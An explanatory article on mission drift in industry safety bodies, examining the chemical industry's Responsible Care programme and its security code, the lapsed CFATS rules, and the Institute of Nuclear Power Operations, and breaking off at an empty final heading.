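# Mission drift in industry safety bodies toward security and competitiveness goals

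## What mission drift means in a safety body

Competing companies sometimes set up a joint organisation to make their products or operations safer. Chemical makers, nuclear utilities, oil companies and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have all done so, often after a disaster or when they expect new laws. The organisation may write standards, inspect its members, test products or pass on warnings. If the firms use it to set rules for themselves, and sometimes to enforce them, it is a self-regulatory body.

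Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organisation's work away from its founding purpose. In a safety body, the usual worry is that money and attention move from preventing accidents to guarding against hostile states and criminals, or to helping members or their country outdo rivals. Such a shift can betray the original purpose or be a sensible response to a danger the founders never faced, and it takes care to tell which.

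### Why rivals found a joint body

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008), a study of the US chemical industry, argues that firms in an industry share a reputation. Customers and regulators usually cannot see how careful any one plant is, so a bad accident at one firm changes how people judge all of them. Barnett and King treat this shared reputation as a kind of commons, like a fishery that a few boats can ruin for everyone. They find some support in research on share prices, in which a drug recall by one company lowered the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals' shares by 1 percent, and General Motors lost more than the recalling firm when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars. The founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities set up after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, described the same problem: "Each licensee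 is a hostage of each other licensee."

This makes firms fear regulation, because governments often treat all the firms in an industry alike. One common rule is easier to administer than many, and officials may be unable to tell good firms from bad. The US government could not work out which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee towards the clean-up. Careful firms therefore have reason to police careless ones before a legislature regulates them all.

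The remaining reason is practical and has little to do with reputation. Serious accidents are rare, so a company with two plants may go decades without one and learn nothing about the fault that will cause the next. If fifty companies report their near misses to a common office, its staff will spot a pattern much sooner. Rivals seldom share such reports directly, so somebody neutral has to collect them.

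These motives can diverge. Sharing reports of near misses makes plants safer, but a body can protect an industry's reputation without making anything safer. Barnett and King point out that joint lobbying or advertising could hold off new rules even if members' performance never improves, and they cite several studies of voluntary environmental programmes in which participants did no better than outsiders. Some bodies had a commercial purpose from the start, so they may not have drifted very far when they later lobby for their members.

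### The kinds of body

The simplest arrangement is a safety programme inside a trade association, a body that represents an industry's interests and in the United States is usually tax-exempt under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme, is one example. The people who oversee the safety work in such a programme answer to the same organisation that lobbies for the industry.

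An independent institute such as INPO has its own board and staff, though the industry pays for it. A standards and testing body writes technical requirements and checks products against them, generally for a fee. The best-known American example is Underwriters Laboratories, which began as a test house for insurers. An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) lets a sector exchange warnings of threats, and both the electricity industry and the American state governments have one. In a government-led consortium, a public agency brings together companies, universities and others, and strongly influences the agenda. In the United States, outside organisations can join such a consortium by signing a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for working with a federal laboratory.

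What counts as drift depends on the kind of body. An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) that works mainly on defending against hackers is doing what its founders wanted, but a body with a mandate to prevent explosions would have to explain why it was doing the same work.

### Safety, security and competitiveness

Safety means protecting people from accidents, malfunctions and other harm caused by a technology, whether intended or not. Security means protecting against deliberate attack, theft or misuse by an adversary. Competitiveness goals are meant to strengthen a company, an industry or a country against its rivals.

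Different jobs involving airliners serve safety, security and competitiveness. A mechanic who checks the wing for cracks works on safety, a guard who screens bags works on security, and a trade minister who urges a foreign airline to buy the national manufacturer's jets is pursuing competitiveness. Screening for bombs is also safety work by the definition above, because a bomb can kill passengers just as a crack can. Catching a thief who copies the wing's drawings serves security and competitiveness but not safety, because the theft harms the manufacturer but no passengers. Sometimes the aims conflict. A reinforced cockpit door keeps out hijackers, but it can also keep out a captain who needs to get back to the controls.

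The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, used the same comparison in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), its response to the renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. It argued that looking only at misuse of AI is like worrying only about who the pilot is and ignoring whether the aeroplane is sound. It also noted that Chinese has a single word, *ānquán*, for safety and security, and linked the change of vocabulary to policymakers' growing habit of treating technology as a form of national power. The group was campaigning for more work on technical faults, so its complaint about narrowing is hardly neutral, but the aeroplane comparison holds up without that complaint.

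A safety body's turn to security is easiest to defend when the danger is new and real. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, as Barnett and King describe, people began to see airliners as potential weapons, and small security breaches that once went unnoticed drew press coverage and demands for stricter procedures. An aviation safety body that ignored this would have served passengers badly. Whether such a body has drifted from its mission depends on whether it added security staff to its safety staff or cut safety staff to pay for them.

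### Selznick and Sills

Sociologists were studying changes of purpose in organisations long before management scholars took up the phrase "mission drift". The classic case is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US federal agency that built dams and worked on flood control, electricity and fertiliser. Philip Selznick published his study of it in 1949. According to *Organizations*, an encyclopedia survey of the field by Blau, Perrow and colleagues, the TVA dealt with hostile local interests by bringing some of its opponents into its own leadership, which Selznick called co-optation. This won the agency support for publicly owned electricity, one of its central aims. But help that might have gone to needy farmers went to relatively well-off ones, because the agency needed their backing. The TVA survived, but its policies changed fundamentally, even though nobody had to rewrite its purposes.

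Safety bodies run the same risk when they seat their biggest funders or most dangerous critics on their committees, because those people bring their own aims along with their support.

David Sills reached a more optimistic conclusion about a different organisation, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. This American charity, known for its March of Dimes, existed to fight polio, and Sills studied it as Jonas Salk's vaccine was ending polio as a major threat. In a 1957 book, he predicted that the foundation would adjust well to having achieved its goal, because its volunteers had already made it into something broader than a single-purpose association. In his 1968 encyclopedia entry *Voluntary Associations*, he reported that his prediction had held and that in 1967 the foundation was thriving on research into birth defects and their treatment.

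The March of Dimes changed its mission partly because it needed money. By its own account, its leader Basil O'Connor had been preparing the next move for five years when he announced the new mission in July 1958. According to Arizona State University's history of the foundation, gifts for polio had begun to shrink once there was a vaccine, which left the polio chapters short of money. But the old job was nearly done, and the foundation did not abandon its polio patients. A newspaper notice of the wider programme, *Toward Greater Victories*, in Utah Digital Newspapers, included a promise that they would go on getting help for as long as they needed care. A financial motive is a reason to look harder at a change of goal, but it does not settle whether the change was bad.

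Sills's entry also covers organisations that adapted less successfully, such as the Townsend organisation, which campaigned during the Depression for government pensions for the old. When the Depression ended and private pensions spread, it turned to providing recreation for its elderly members and supported itself through retail sales, while its membership fell sharply. It had outlived its cause and continued largely for its own sake. Sills cautioned that a few case studies cannot establish when organisations adapt well and when they do not.

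Recent management research has reached a similar position. Grimes (2019), writing for investors, calls it "a lazy and often false assumption" that new directions must damage an organisation. In *Anchors Aweigh*, the academic version of the argument, Grimes, Williams and Zhao argue that a change of course can make an organisation look inauthentic or responsive to a changing world, depending partly on how its leaders handle the change.

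The polio foundation could say it had finished its original work, but a safety body that takes up security rarely can, because chemical plants can always leak and reactors can always overheat. It has to argue instead that there is a new danger, and it then matters a good deal whether its work on preventing accidents continues.

### Four tests for drift

Grimes and colleagues define mission drift as a gap that outsiders perceive between an organisation's actions and its image. This definition suits a safety body less well than a company with customers to lose, because hardly anyone outside the industry reads the body's technical bulletins, and it could change a great deal before anybody noticed. The body's own records are a better guide, because they can show changes in the wording of its mandate, the work it produces, its money and staff, and who makes its decisions.

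The wording is the easiest sign to check and the least reliable by itself. Sills warns in his entry that a charter, the founding documents and rules that state a body's purpose and who may change it, is "no guarantee" of what the organisation will do. Charles Perrow's part of the survey by Blau and colleagues describes a hospital whose official goals changed only gradually while its "operative" goals, the ones visible in its actual policies, moved much further. It went from serving poor Jewish patients to serving middle-class patients, Jewish and gentile, and put more into research relative to teaching. Wording can also change when goals do not, and the Center for AI Policy conceded that this may be true of the new name of Britain's institute.

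One can judge a safety body's work by reading what its staff produce. Suppose a body used to issue twenty accident bulletins a year and now issues five, along with thirty alerts about foreign hackers. Its work has changed, even if the wording of its mandate has not. Counting alone can mislead, because a week-long plant inspection and a two-page newsletter each count as one item, so the content needs reading as well.

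A safety body's budget and staffing often show its leadership's priorities better than the statements the leadership endorses do. These figures need interpreting, as in the example below.

Finally, mission drift can involve changes in who makes decisions, including who sits on the board, who votes, and who can veto a project or dismiss the director. These changes deserve attention even while everything else looks normal. At the TVA, outsiders gained influence over decisions before the policies changed.

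These tests will not always give the same result. A body that changes its wording but keeps the same work, funding and decision-makers has probably just rebranded. If its work, funding and decision-makers change while the wording stays the same, it has quietly drifted.

### A budget that grows while safety's share shrinks

A hypothetical safety body's budget grows from $5 million to $12 million over some years, while the share spent on safety work falls from 80 percent to 40 percent.

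| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $5.0m | $12.0m |
| Safety share | 80% | 40% |
| Safety spending | $4.0m | $4.8m |
| All other spending | $1.0m | $7.2m |

A critic can fairly say that safety's share of spending has halved, and the director can fairly reply that safety spending is up by a fifth. The critic is comparing safety with everything else the body now does, while the director is comparing it with what the body spent on safety before. Both can be right because only $0.8 million of the $7 million in new money went to safety, while other spending grew about sevenfold.

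For a worker at a member's plant, the amount spent on safety is a better measure than its share of the budget, because the amount limits how much inspection the body can pay for. But if wages and prices rose by more than 20 percent over the same years, $4.8 million buys less safety work than $4.0 million did before. If the membership doubled from 20 firms to 40, safety spending per firm fell from $200,000 to $120,000.

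Safety's share of the budget is a better guide to what kind of organisation a body has become than the amount it spends on safety. The board's hours do not grow with the budget, so a safety programme that falls from four-fifths of spending to two-fifths will probably get less of the directors' time. It may also be more vulnerable to cuts when money runs short, because most of the staff now work on something else.

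The source of the new money also matters. If a government gave $7 million that could be spent only on security, the board could not have chosen to spend it on safety, and the $0.8 million increase must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from cuts to other work. If members paid the $7 million as ordinary dues, the board could have kept safety at 80 percent by spending $9.6 million on it, and chose not to. The table would then be much stronger evidence of drift.

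### What charter, membership and funding control

The charter sets out the body's purpose and, more usefully, the procedure for changing it. If a simple majority of member firms can rewrite the purpose, the charter protects safety only as long as most members want it to. Requiring a larger majority, or the consent of someone outside the industry, makes a change slower and more visible. But change should remain possible. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, a research summary from the Tuck School of Business, lists a forum for negotiating new rules among the features of more effective schemes, along with impartial compliance checks and outside pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. The strongest form of that pressure is a regulatory backstop, a public regulator able to step in if self-regulation fails.

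Membership rules determine whose interests are represented and who can be expelled. According to Barnett and King, outsiders can learn something about a firm from its membership only if joining is too burdensome for poor performers, good performers gain enough to want to join, a credible third party checks compliance, and outsiders can reward or punish individual firms. Without conditions like these, a scheme invites adverse selection, in which weak enforcement attracts the firms with the most to hide. Admitting new kinds of members can also shift a body's aims with no change to the charter. If a chemical safety council admits a dozen companies that sell surveillance equipment as voting members, its next work plan is likely to include more on intruders.

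Funders can weaken a programme by withholding money, even if they never vote against it. Grimes and colleagues argue that when leaders have little freedom over their own resources, they turn their attention towards whoever controls the largest share of what they might receive. For a safety body, that could be a few large firms that pay most of the dues, the customers who buy its product tests, or a ministry offering a grant. Plentiful money doesn't prevent drift, because an organisation with a lot to spare tends to indulge pet projects, and some of those grow until they affect its core business. A safety body is probably best off with an income that covers its safety work and that no single payer can withdraw.

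## Responsible Care: the chemical industry's safety programme and its security code

Responsible Care is the chemical industry's own set of rules on safety, health and pollution. It grew out of the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people. Canadian producers started the programme in the mid-1980s. By 2000, according to a Canadian case study by Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it.

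In the United States, the programme belongs to a trade association, the American Chemistry Council (ACC), formerly the Chemical Manufacturers Association. *Taking and Sharing Responsibility* (2002), in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, dates the programme's adoption to 1988. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), an early statistical study of the programme, reports that members did not ratify it until October 1989.

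A handful of sulfuric acid makers founded the association's forerunner in 1872, long before its safety work began, to protect members from damaging regulation, and it never stopped doing so. Responsible Care was therefore a safety mandate inside a lobbying body from the beginning. The programme's official purpose was to improve members' environmental and safety record and thereby the public's opinion of them. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent to 14 percent, and in industry polls only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from the rest.

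### Six codes and no penalties

Every member of the association had to take part. Firms accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which covered emergency planning with neighbours, pollution, process safety (keeping dangerous chemicals contained during manufacture), workers' health, distribution, and the care of products after they left the plant. The codes contained more than 100 management practices. They specified what a company had to set up but let it decide how much to achieve. The pollution code, for instance, called for continuing reductions in waste but set no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices.

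The association checked its members only lightly. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association. The stated policy was to expel members who persistently ignored the programme, but when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never done so. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because American antitrust rules restrict how far competitors may punish one another. By contrast, the nuclear industry's institute, INPO, could count on a federal regulator with the power to shut a reactor down.

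### Whether members cleaned up faster

Accidents are too rare to judge any one firm by, so King and Lenox measured pollution. Since 1987 American plants above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). King and Lenox used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

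Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by how small a spill triggers an emergency report, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and product line would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more, and its improvement was the change in its score from one year to the next.

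Members improved more slowly than non-members in the main regressions. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies on the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, so it was unlikely to detect an effect even if there was one. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed members' improvement, and more confident that it had not sped it up.

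The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members kept roughly their old pace. King and Lenox suggested that Responsible Care may have drawn the attention of campaigners and officials to the firms outside it. They also offered a more innocent explanation, that members may have reported their emissions more fully and so looked dirtier than they were.

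A harder problem is that firms choose whether to join Responsible Care, and those that join may differ in ways the data do not record. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by using the fact that a company joins as a whole while each of its plants pollutes separately. Suppose, to take their example, that local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow now has to do some of the work the programme requires anyway, so joining costs it less and it is more likely to join. But the pressure in New Jersey has no direct effect on a Dow plant in Louisiana. If pollution in Louisiana changes when Dow comes under such pressure elsewhere, membership is the likely cause. The method fails if Dow carries cleaner techniques from one plant to the other, although this would make the programme look better than it was.

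The version of their study published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average, compared with statistically equivalent plants whose owners had not joined. Members' pollution did not necessarily grow over time, because pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year. On this estimate, membership set a plant back nearly four years.

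An earlier draft found a 7 to 9 percent increase in air pollution per employee, but only in some versions of the analysis. The estimates vary so much that I would put little weight on the exact figure.

 Both teams did agree that members had not cleaned up faster than outsiders.

### Adverse selection and free riding

One explanation is adverse selection. Dirty firms have the most to gain from membership, because campaigners, regulators and lawyers are most likely to target them. King and Lenox compare membership to insurance, because a company that has a spill can point to Responsible Care as proof that it followed accepted practice. They found that members in 1990 were dirtier than other firms in the same lines of business.

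The evidence for adverse selection is weaker than this suggests. Many of the 1990 members had presumably joined the trade association before the programme existed, perhaps for its lobbying. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 looked much like existing members, and King and Lenox did not find dirty firms joining or clean firms leaving in large numbers.

Free riding fits the results better. A company that cuts its pollution pays the whole cost, while every chemical maker shares the better reputation, so each has a reason to let the others do the work. A large company such as Du Pont may act anyway, because its own reputation makes up so much of the industry's. Smaller members could sign the yearly form and carry on as before, which is consistent with members keeping their old pace after 1990. *Policing pollution*, a study of the programme for the Australian Institute of Criminology, concluded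 that voluntary compliance by most firms may depend on forcing the few who would otherwise ride free to follow the code.

Responsible Care did help the industry's reputation. Before the programme, an accident at one chemical company was increasingly harming the others, and Barnett and King found that this harm shrank once the programme was in place.

### Accidents and outside certification

The best evidence for the programme concerns accidents, the danger that prompted it. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, again allowing for firms' choice to join. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A simpler method, which matched members' plants with similar non-member plants, put the figure at only 0.66. Even the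 smaller effect would save $180 million a year.

The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but the same two researchers found that the programme worsened pollution and reduced accidents, so they were probably not looking for a particular answer. Both results can be true. An explosion stops production and makes the news, so companies have their own reasons to follow the process safety code. They have less reason to cut routine emissions, which do neither.

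The ACC at first resisted King and Lenox's criticism. According to King's later account for the Tuck School of Business, the ACC then changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a system for disciplining non-compliant firms. King thought these changes were helping, and cited research in which participants had become more likely to run environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste.

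Later studies of certification were less encouraging. The ACC made it compulsory from 2005, which allowed researchers to compare members with non-members before and after. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) made this comparison for 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants. This may be because an auditor can confirm that a company has a management system without checking how much pollution it has prevented. Outside checks also add little if members had already made the cheap safety improvements.

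### The Security Code

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the industry also had to consider the risk of terrorism. By February 2002, the ACC had made security programmes compulsory for its members and promised a new security code by June, ISHN reported in *Chemical companies to boost security* (2002). This became the seventh Responsible Care code.

The American Chemistry Council's *Implementation Guide for Responsible Care Security Code of Management Practices* (2002) sets out thirteen practices. A company had to analyse the threats to its sites, the sites' weak points and the likely consequences of an attack, using a recognised method such as that of Sandia National Laboratories. It then had to install security measures in proportion to the risk, protect its computer networks and process controls, train staff, run drills, report credible threats to the police and audit the results.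 The security measures could include fences and access controls, but also changing a production process or replacing a dangerous material.

The code also required an outside check, which the six older codes had lacked for more than a decade. Firefighters, police officers, insurance auditors or government officials had to confirm that a site had put in place the security measures the company had promised. The requirement applied only to chemical sites where an incident could affect people outside the site. The guide advised companies to consult the same people while choosing their measures, but nobody outside the company could reject a weak plan.

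### The argument over a federal law

Both sides in Congress could cite the code. The industry treated it as evidence that companies would act without being forced. Jack Gerard, then the ACC's chief executive, said in a statement carried by Security Magazine that members "didn't wait for an act of Congress". The magazine reported that the ACC's 133 members accounted for about 85 percent of American chemical capacity. A U.S. Senate committee report on a 2002 security bill acknowledged the code but described remaining security gaps.

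In 2003 the congressional audit office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), used a different measure and reported that ACC members ran about 1,000 of the facilities that EPA required to have accident risk plans, or 7 percent. The earlier figure can also be right, because the ACC's members are big producers, while thousands of distributors, water works, fertiliser stores and other sites hold dangerous chemicals. The code could not bind these sites unless they belonged to the ACC or a group with similar rules. GAO also found that no federal agency was tracking what plants had done, and concluded that a law would work better.

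By the time GAO published *Homeland Security* (2006), two other trade associations had made similar security rules a condition of membership, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted authority over the industry. The hardest disagreement was about "inherently safer technologies", meaning less dangerous chemicals or processes. If a plant stops storing a poisonous gas, neither sabotage nor an accident can release it there. GAO wanted DHS to study the idea with EPA. DHS objected that safer technologies tend to move risks elsewhere, and industry representatives and others were divided over whether a law should require them. The ACC's code required companies to consider such approaches but not to adopt them.

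### Whether security displaced safety

The turn to security was a response to a real change, but accidents remained the greater danger. Schierow (2006), in *Chemical Facility Security*, a report for Congress, judged the near-term risk of death and injury from terrorism at chemical plants to be low relative to the likelihood of accidents. Moving a programme's effort from preventing accidents to preventing attacks would therefore have been a poor choice.

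On paper, the ACC added security to its safety work. The 2002 guide instructed companies to apply the new code alongside the older ones and presented security as an extension of the industry's safety culture. That autumn, the ACC told the Duke Chronicle, for *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that a "modernized management system" had replaced the earlier codes and that a compulsory security programme was also in place. The safety requirements had moved into the management system, so replacing the codes did not remove them. Outside auditors began to certify the system a few years later.

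The accident data studied by Li and colleagues run from 1996 to 2010, so they allow a rough test of whether security drew much attention away from safety. If it had, members' accident record should have worsened relative to that of non-members. Li and colleagues found no significant change after 2005. This is only weak evidence against a large displacement, because the security code was already three years old in 2005 and non-members were also spending more on security.

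A smaller drift could have happened inside member companies. Executives told GAO that security costs were a burden, especially for smaller firms, and a plant manager with a fixed budget may have paid for cameras by putting off maintenance. But at the association, the same board of chemical executives adopted the safety codes and later the security code, and both served the association's old aim of limiting regulation.

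The environmental side of Responsible Care continues. In the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024), members report cutting sulphur oxide emissions by 45 percent and nitrogen oxides by 19 percent since 2017. Their emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose by 2 percent, which the ACC attributes to a 14 percent increase in the number of facilities reporting them. These are the association's own figures and have no comparison group, so they are better evidence that the work continues than of the programme's effect. On the whole, security seems to have been added to the environmental work without replacing it.

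### The federal programme and its lapse

The federal government took over part of the job in 2007, when DHS set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the DHS agency that later ran the programme, identified high-risk sites mainly by the amounts and concentrations of dangerous chemicals they held. According to GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026), CFATS covered about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities in 2023.

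Each high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards. The Congressional Research Service, in *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*, explains that CISA did not prescribe particular measures, so companies kept some of the freedom they had under the ACC's code. But CISA had to approve each plan, sent inspectors about every two years and could order a company to correct its failings, which gave the rules a regulatory backstop that the voluntary code had lacked.

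The programme's legal authority expired in July 2023 because Congress did not renew it. Bulk Transporter reported in *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* that a trade group for specialty chemical makers had urged senators to pass the renewal quickly. The industry had once boasted of not waiting for Congress, but it now wanted Congress to keep the rules. One likely reason is again free riding, since a federal standard binds careless competitors as well as careful ones.

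CISA cancelled its upcoming inspections, and its roughly 100 inspectors turned to voluntary work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. Four months later CISA estimated that at least 200 new facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals that needed better protection.

More than three years on, nothing has replaced CFATS. Owners of high-risk plants now decide for themselves how much security they need, and CISA has no power to make them assess it. The agency still offers ChemLock, a voluntary programme of free advice, site assessments and exercises, but limited some of its services in 2025 for lack of resources. CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 a year later. In January 2026 the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News reported that the agency's budget proposal would end ChemLock (*Reader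 comment FY 2026 CISA budget*, 2026).

The industry's code has therefore outlasted the federal rules. The American Chemistry Council revised the code in 2021, and its current description, *Responsible Care Security Code*, lists ten practices instead of the original thirteen. The code has also acquired commercial value because DHS recognises it under the SAFETY Act, a federal law that limits companies' liability after terrorist attacks. Nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits under Responsible Care, but the code still does not bind non-members.

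The ACC also cannot replace the part of CFATS that companies miss most. Under the programme, CISA checked the names of people with access to dangerous chemicals against the government's terrorist watchlist, which private companies cannot see. When the programme lapsed, CISA was vetting about 500,000 people, which cost about $500,000 a year. In September 2026, GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer the checks on a voluntary basis, but CISA did not agree.

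## The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations: a mandate kept

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The containment building held, but the public reaction kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades. Utilities whose reactors had run without trouble suffered along with the plant's owner. In December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit with a mission to promote safety and reliability in running commercial nuclear plants.

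The Kemeny Commission, President Carter's inquiry into the accident, had told the industry in October to set and police its own standards. INPO's *Member Services* says the utilities were responding to that advice. But *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (Nuclear News, 2026) says they created the institute without federal direction, and the commission then named it as a suitable body to set standards and evaluate plants. Since the commission could already name INPO in October, the utilities must have started planning before its report.

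The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth study of the institute, comes from the same fear that INPO's founding chairman voiced, that an accident at any one utility could ruin the rest. Rees calls the result "communitarian regulation", because the pressure on each company comes largely from its peers. The utilities oversee INPO, but they also gave it "ample authority to bring pressure for change on individual members", according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. It helped that most utilities in 1979 were monopolies in their own territories, so a power company in Georgia could tell one in Illinois how to prevent a pump failure without losing customers.

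### How INPO evaluates a plant

In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for the oil industry and described its evaluations in detail. At that time INPO evaluated each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors and a third were industry employees on loan for 18 to 24 months. The rest were peers who joined for one visit and could not come from the utility under inspection.

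An evaluation took five to six weeks. The team spent two weeks studying data the plant sent ahead, then two weeks on site watching operations, maintenance and engineering, as well as control-room staff handling simulated emergencies. It spent another week writing up its findings and perhaps one more reviewing them with INPO's president. INPO discouraged box-ticking, so its reports were not checklists. Inspectors also looked at habits that cross departments, such as whether a plant found and corrected its own mistakes.

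The plant then had to document how it would fix each problem. INPO followed up on weak plants and arranged help from others. It posted useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant, and showed the assessment only to the utility's chief executive and site managers.

INPO also graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. At its annual conference, INPO's president took the 26 utility chief executives into a private room and revealed every site's grade. About 40 percent of plants had a 1, 40 to 50 percent a 2, and 10 to 15 percent a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and INPO had not given that grade since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all the guests, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

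Chief executives who rarely think about valve maintenance will think about it if they may have to explain to 25 people, whose own businesses are at risk, why their plant received a poor rating of 4. Those people can also lend experienced staff to a struggling plant. Responsible Care had no such peer pressure or support in its first decade, when each chemical company graded itself.

### Insurance and the regulator

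Utilities insure their plants against damage, decontamination costs and lost output through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company owned by the industry. According to the oil spill commission, NEIL's staff could visit INPO's office at least once a year to read its plant ratings, but could not take copies. Plants with top ratings paid lower premiums.

NEIL also made it hard to leave INPO, so membership was close to compulsory in practice, though legally voluntary. A utility that quit had to notify the insurer promptly and show how it would get equivalent oversight elsewhere. No utility had ever tried this, and if one had, NEIL's board would quickly have discussed cancelling its cover.

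Unlike the NRC, INPO has no legal power to close a reactor. INPO's staff met the NRC four times a year to discuss trends, and told it when they found serious problems at a plant. The NRC also relies on INPO to accredit the utilities' training programmes, and checks the process annually. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO executive said that accreditation was the only part of INPO's work tied directly to NRC regulation. Each accrediting panel has five members, three of them from outside the utilities.

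### Peach Bottom

INPO's dispute with Philadelphia Electric over its Peach Bottom plant tested whether the utilities would let their institute act against another utility. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. A year later they found that performance was still declining, according to *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, compiled by the local watchdog group TMIA. INPO's president, Zack Pate, then wrote to the company's chairman that standards at the station were "unacceptably low". More inspections, meetings and letters followed, but the company still did not satisfy INPO.

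On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The oil spill commission credited INPO's concerns with prompting the order. At a later NRC meeting, the agency's chairman attributed it to an investigation that had found inattentive operators in the control room and managers who failed to correct them. It is therefore uncertain how much INPO's warnings contributed.

INPO's influence is clearer in what followed. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan for restarting the plant, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned it as seriously flawed. In January 1988 INPO bypassed the managers and sent a confidential letter to a special committee of the company's board, describing failings at headquarters as well as at the plant (INPO, 1988). Just over three weeks later the company's president resigned. TMIA (2019) quotes INPO's verdict that Peach Bottom "was an embarrassment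 to the industry and to the nation".

So INPO was willing to help remove a member's leadership, and other utilities noticed. But private pressure had failed for more than two years while operators slept, and the managers lost their jobs only after the NRC had closed the plant. INPO's criticism of the restart plan was effective partly because the company needed the NRC's permission to restart.

### What kept the mandate

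Utility chief executives make up most of INPO's board, much as chemical executives run the American Chemistry Council. Industry leadership therefore cannot explain why INPO kept its purpose and enforced it better than Responsible Care did.

One difference is INPO's narrow mission, which covers the operation of commercial nuclear plants. Anyone who proposes that it do something else has to justify the work as helping plants run safely and reliably. When Gallier asked about proposals to loosen radiation limits, Jeff Place, INPO's executive vice president for industry strategy, replied that "we're not involved in policymaking".

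Another reason is that the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, does the lobbying. An organisation that inspected plants and also had to persuade Congress that they were safe would be tempted to soften its inspections. The arrangement still holds. When NRC staff proposed cutting inspections in 2026, they listed three industry letters that they had considered, all from NEI.

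The funding also helps because each utility pays according to the number of reactors it owns, so one that dislikes its grade cannot simply cut its contribution. INPO had a budget of $99 million in fiscal 2010 and matched industry salaries, which let it hire inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected.

INPO's separation from NEI has limits, because many utilities pay for both. The two also work together on training courses and on an AI language model that will draw on decades of plant data. The separation therefore depends on the utilities continuing to want it, though these ties do not make INPO a lobbyist.

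### Security after 2001

The attacks of September 11, 2001 led the chemical industry to write a security code, but they seem to have changed INPO's work very little. When the oil spill commission described INPO's evaluations a decade later, it listed operations, maintenance, engineering, training, radiation exposure and safety culture, but not guards or defences against sabotage.

The most likely reason INPO kept to its mandate is that the NRC already regulated security. Physical protection was one of the seven areas NRC inspections covered, and the agency substantially re-evaluated its security inspections after the September 11 attacks, according to *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*. The chemical industry had no such regulator in 2001, so its trade association took on the work. A strong public regulator can help a safety body keep to its mandate by doing work the body might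 otherwise take on.

Recent changes have not given INPO this work either. The NRC runs mock attacks on plants to test their guards. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the NRC will stop leading these drills by 2028, and plant operators will run them while it observes.

### Cost-cutting and growth

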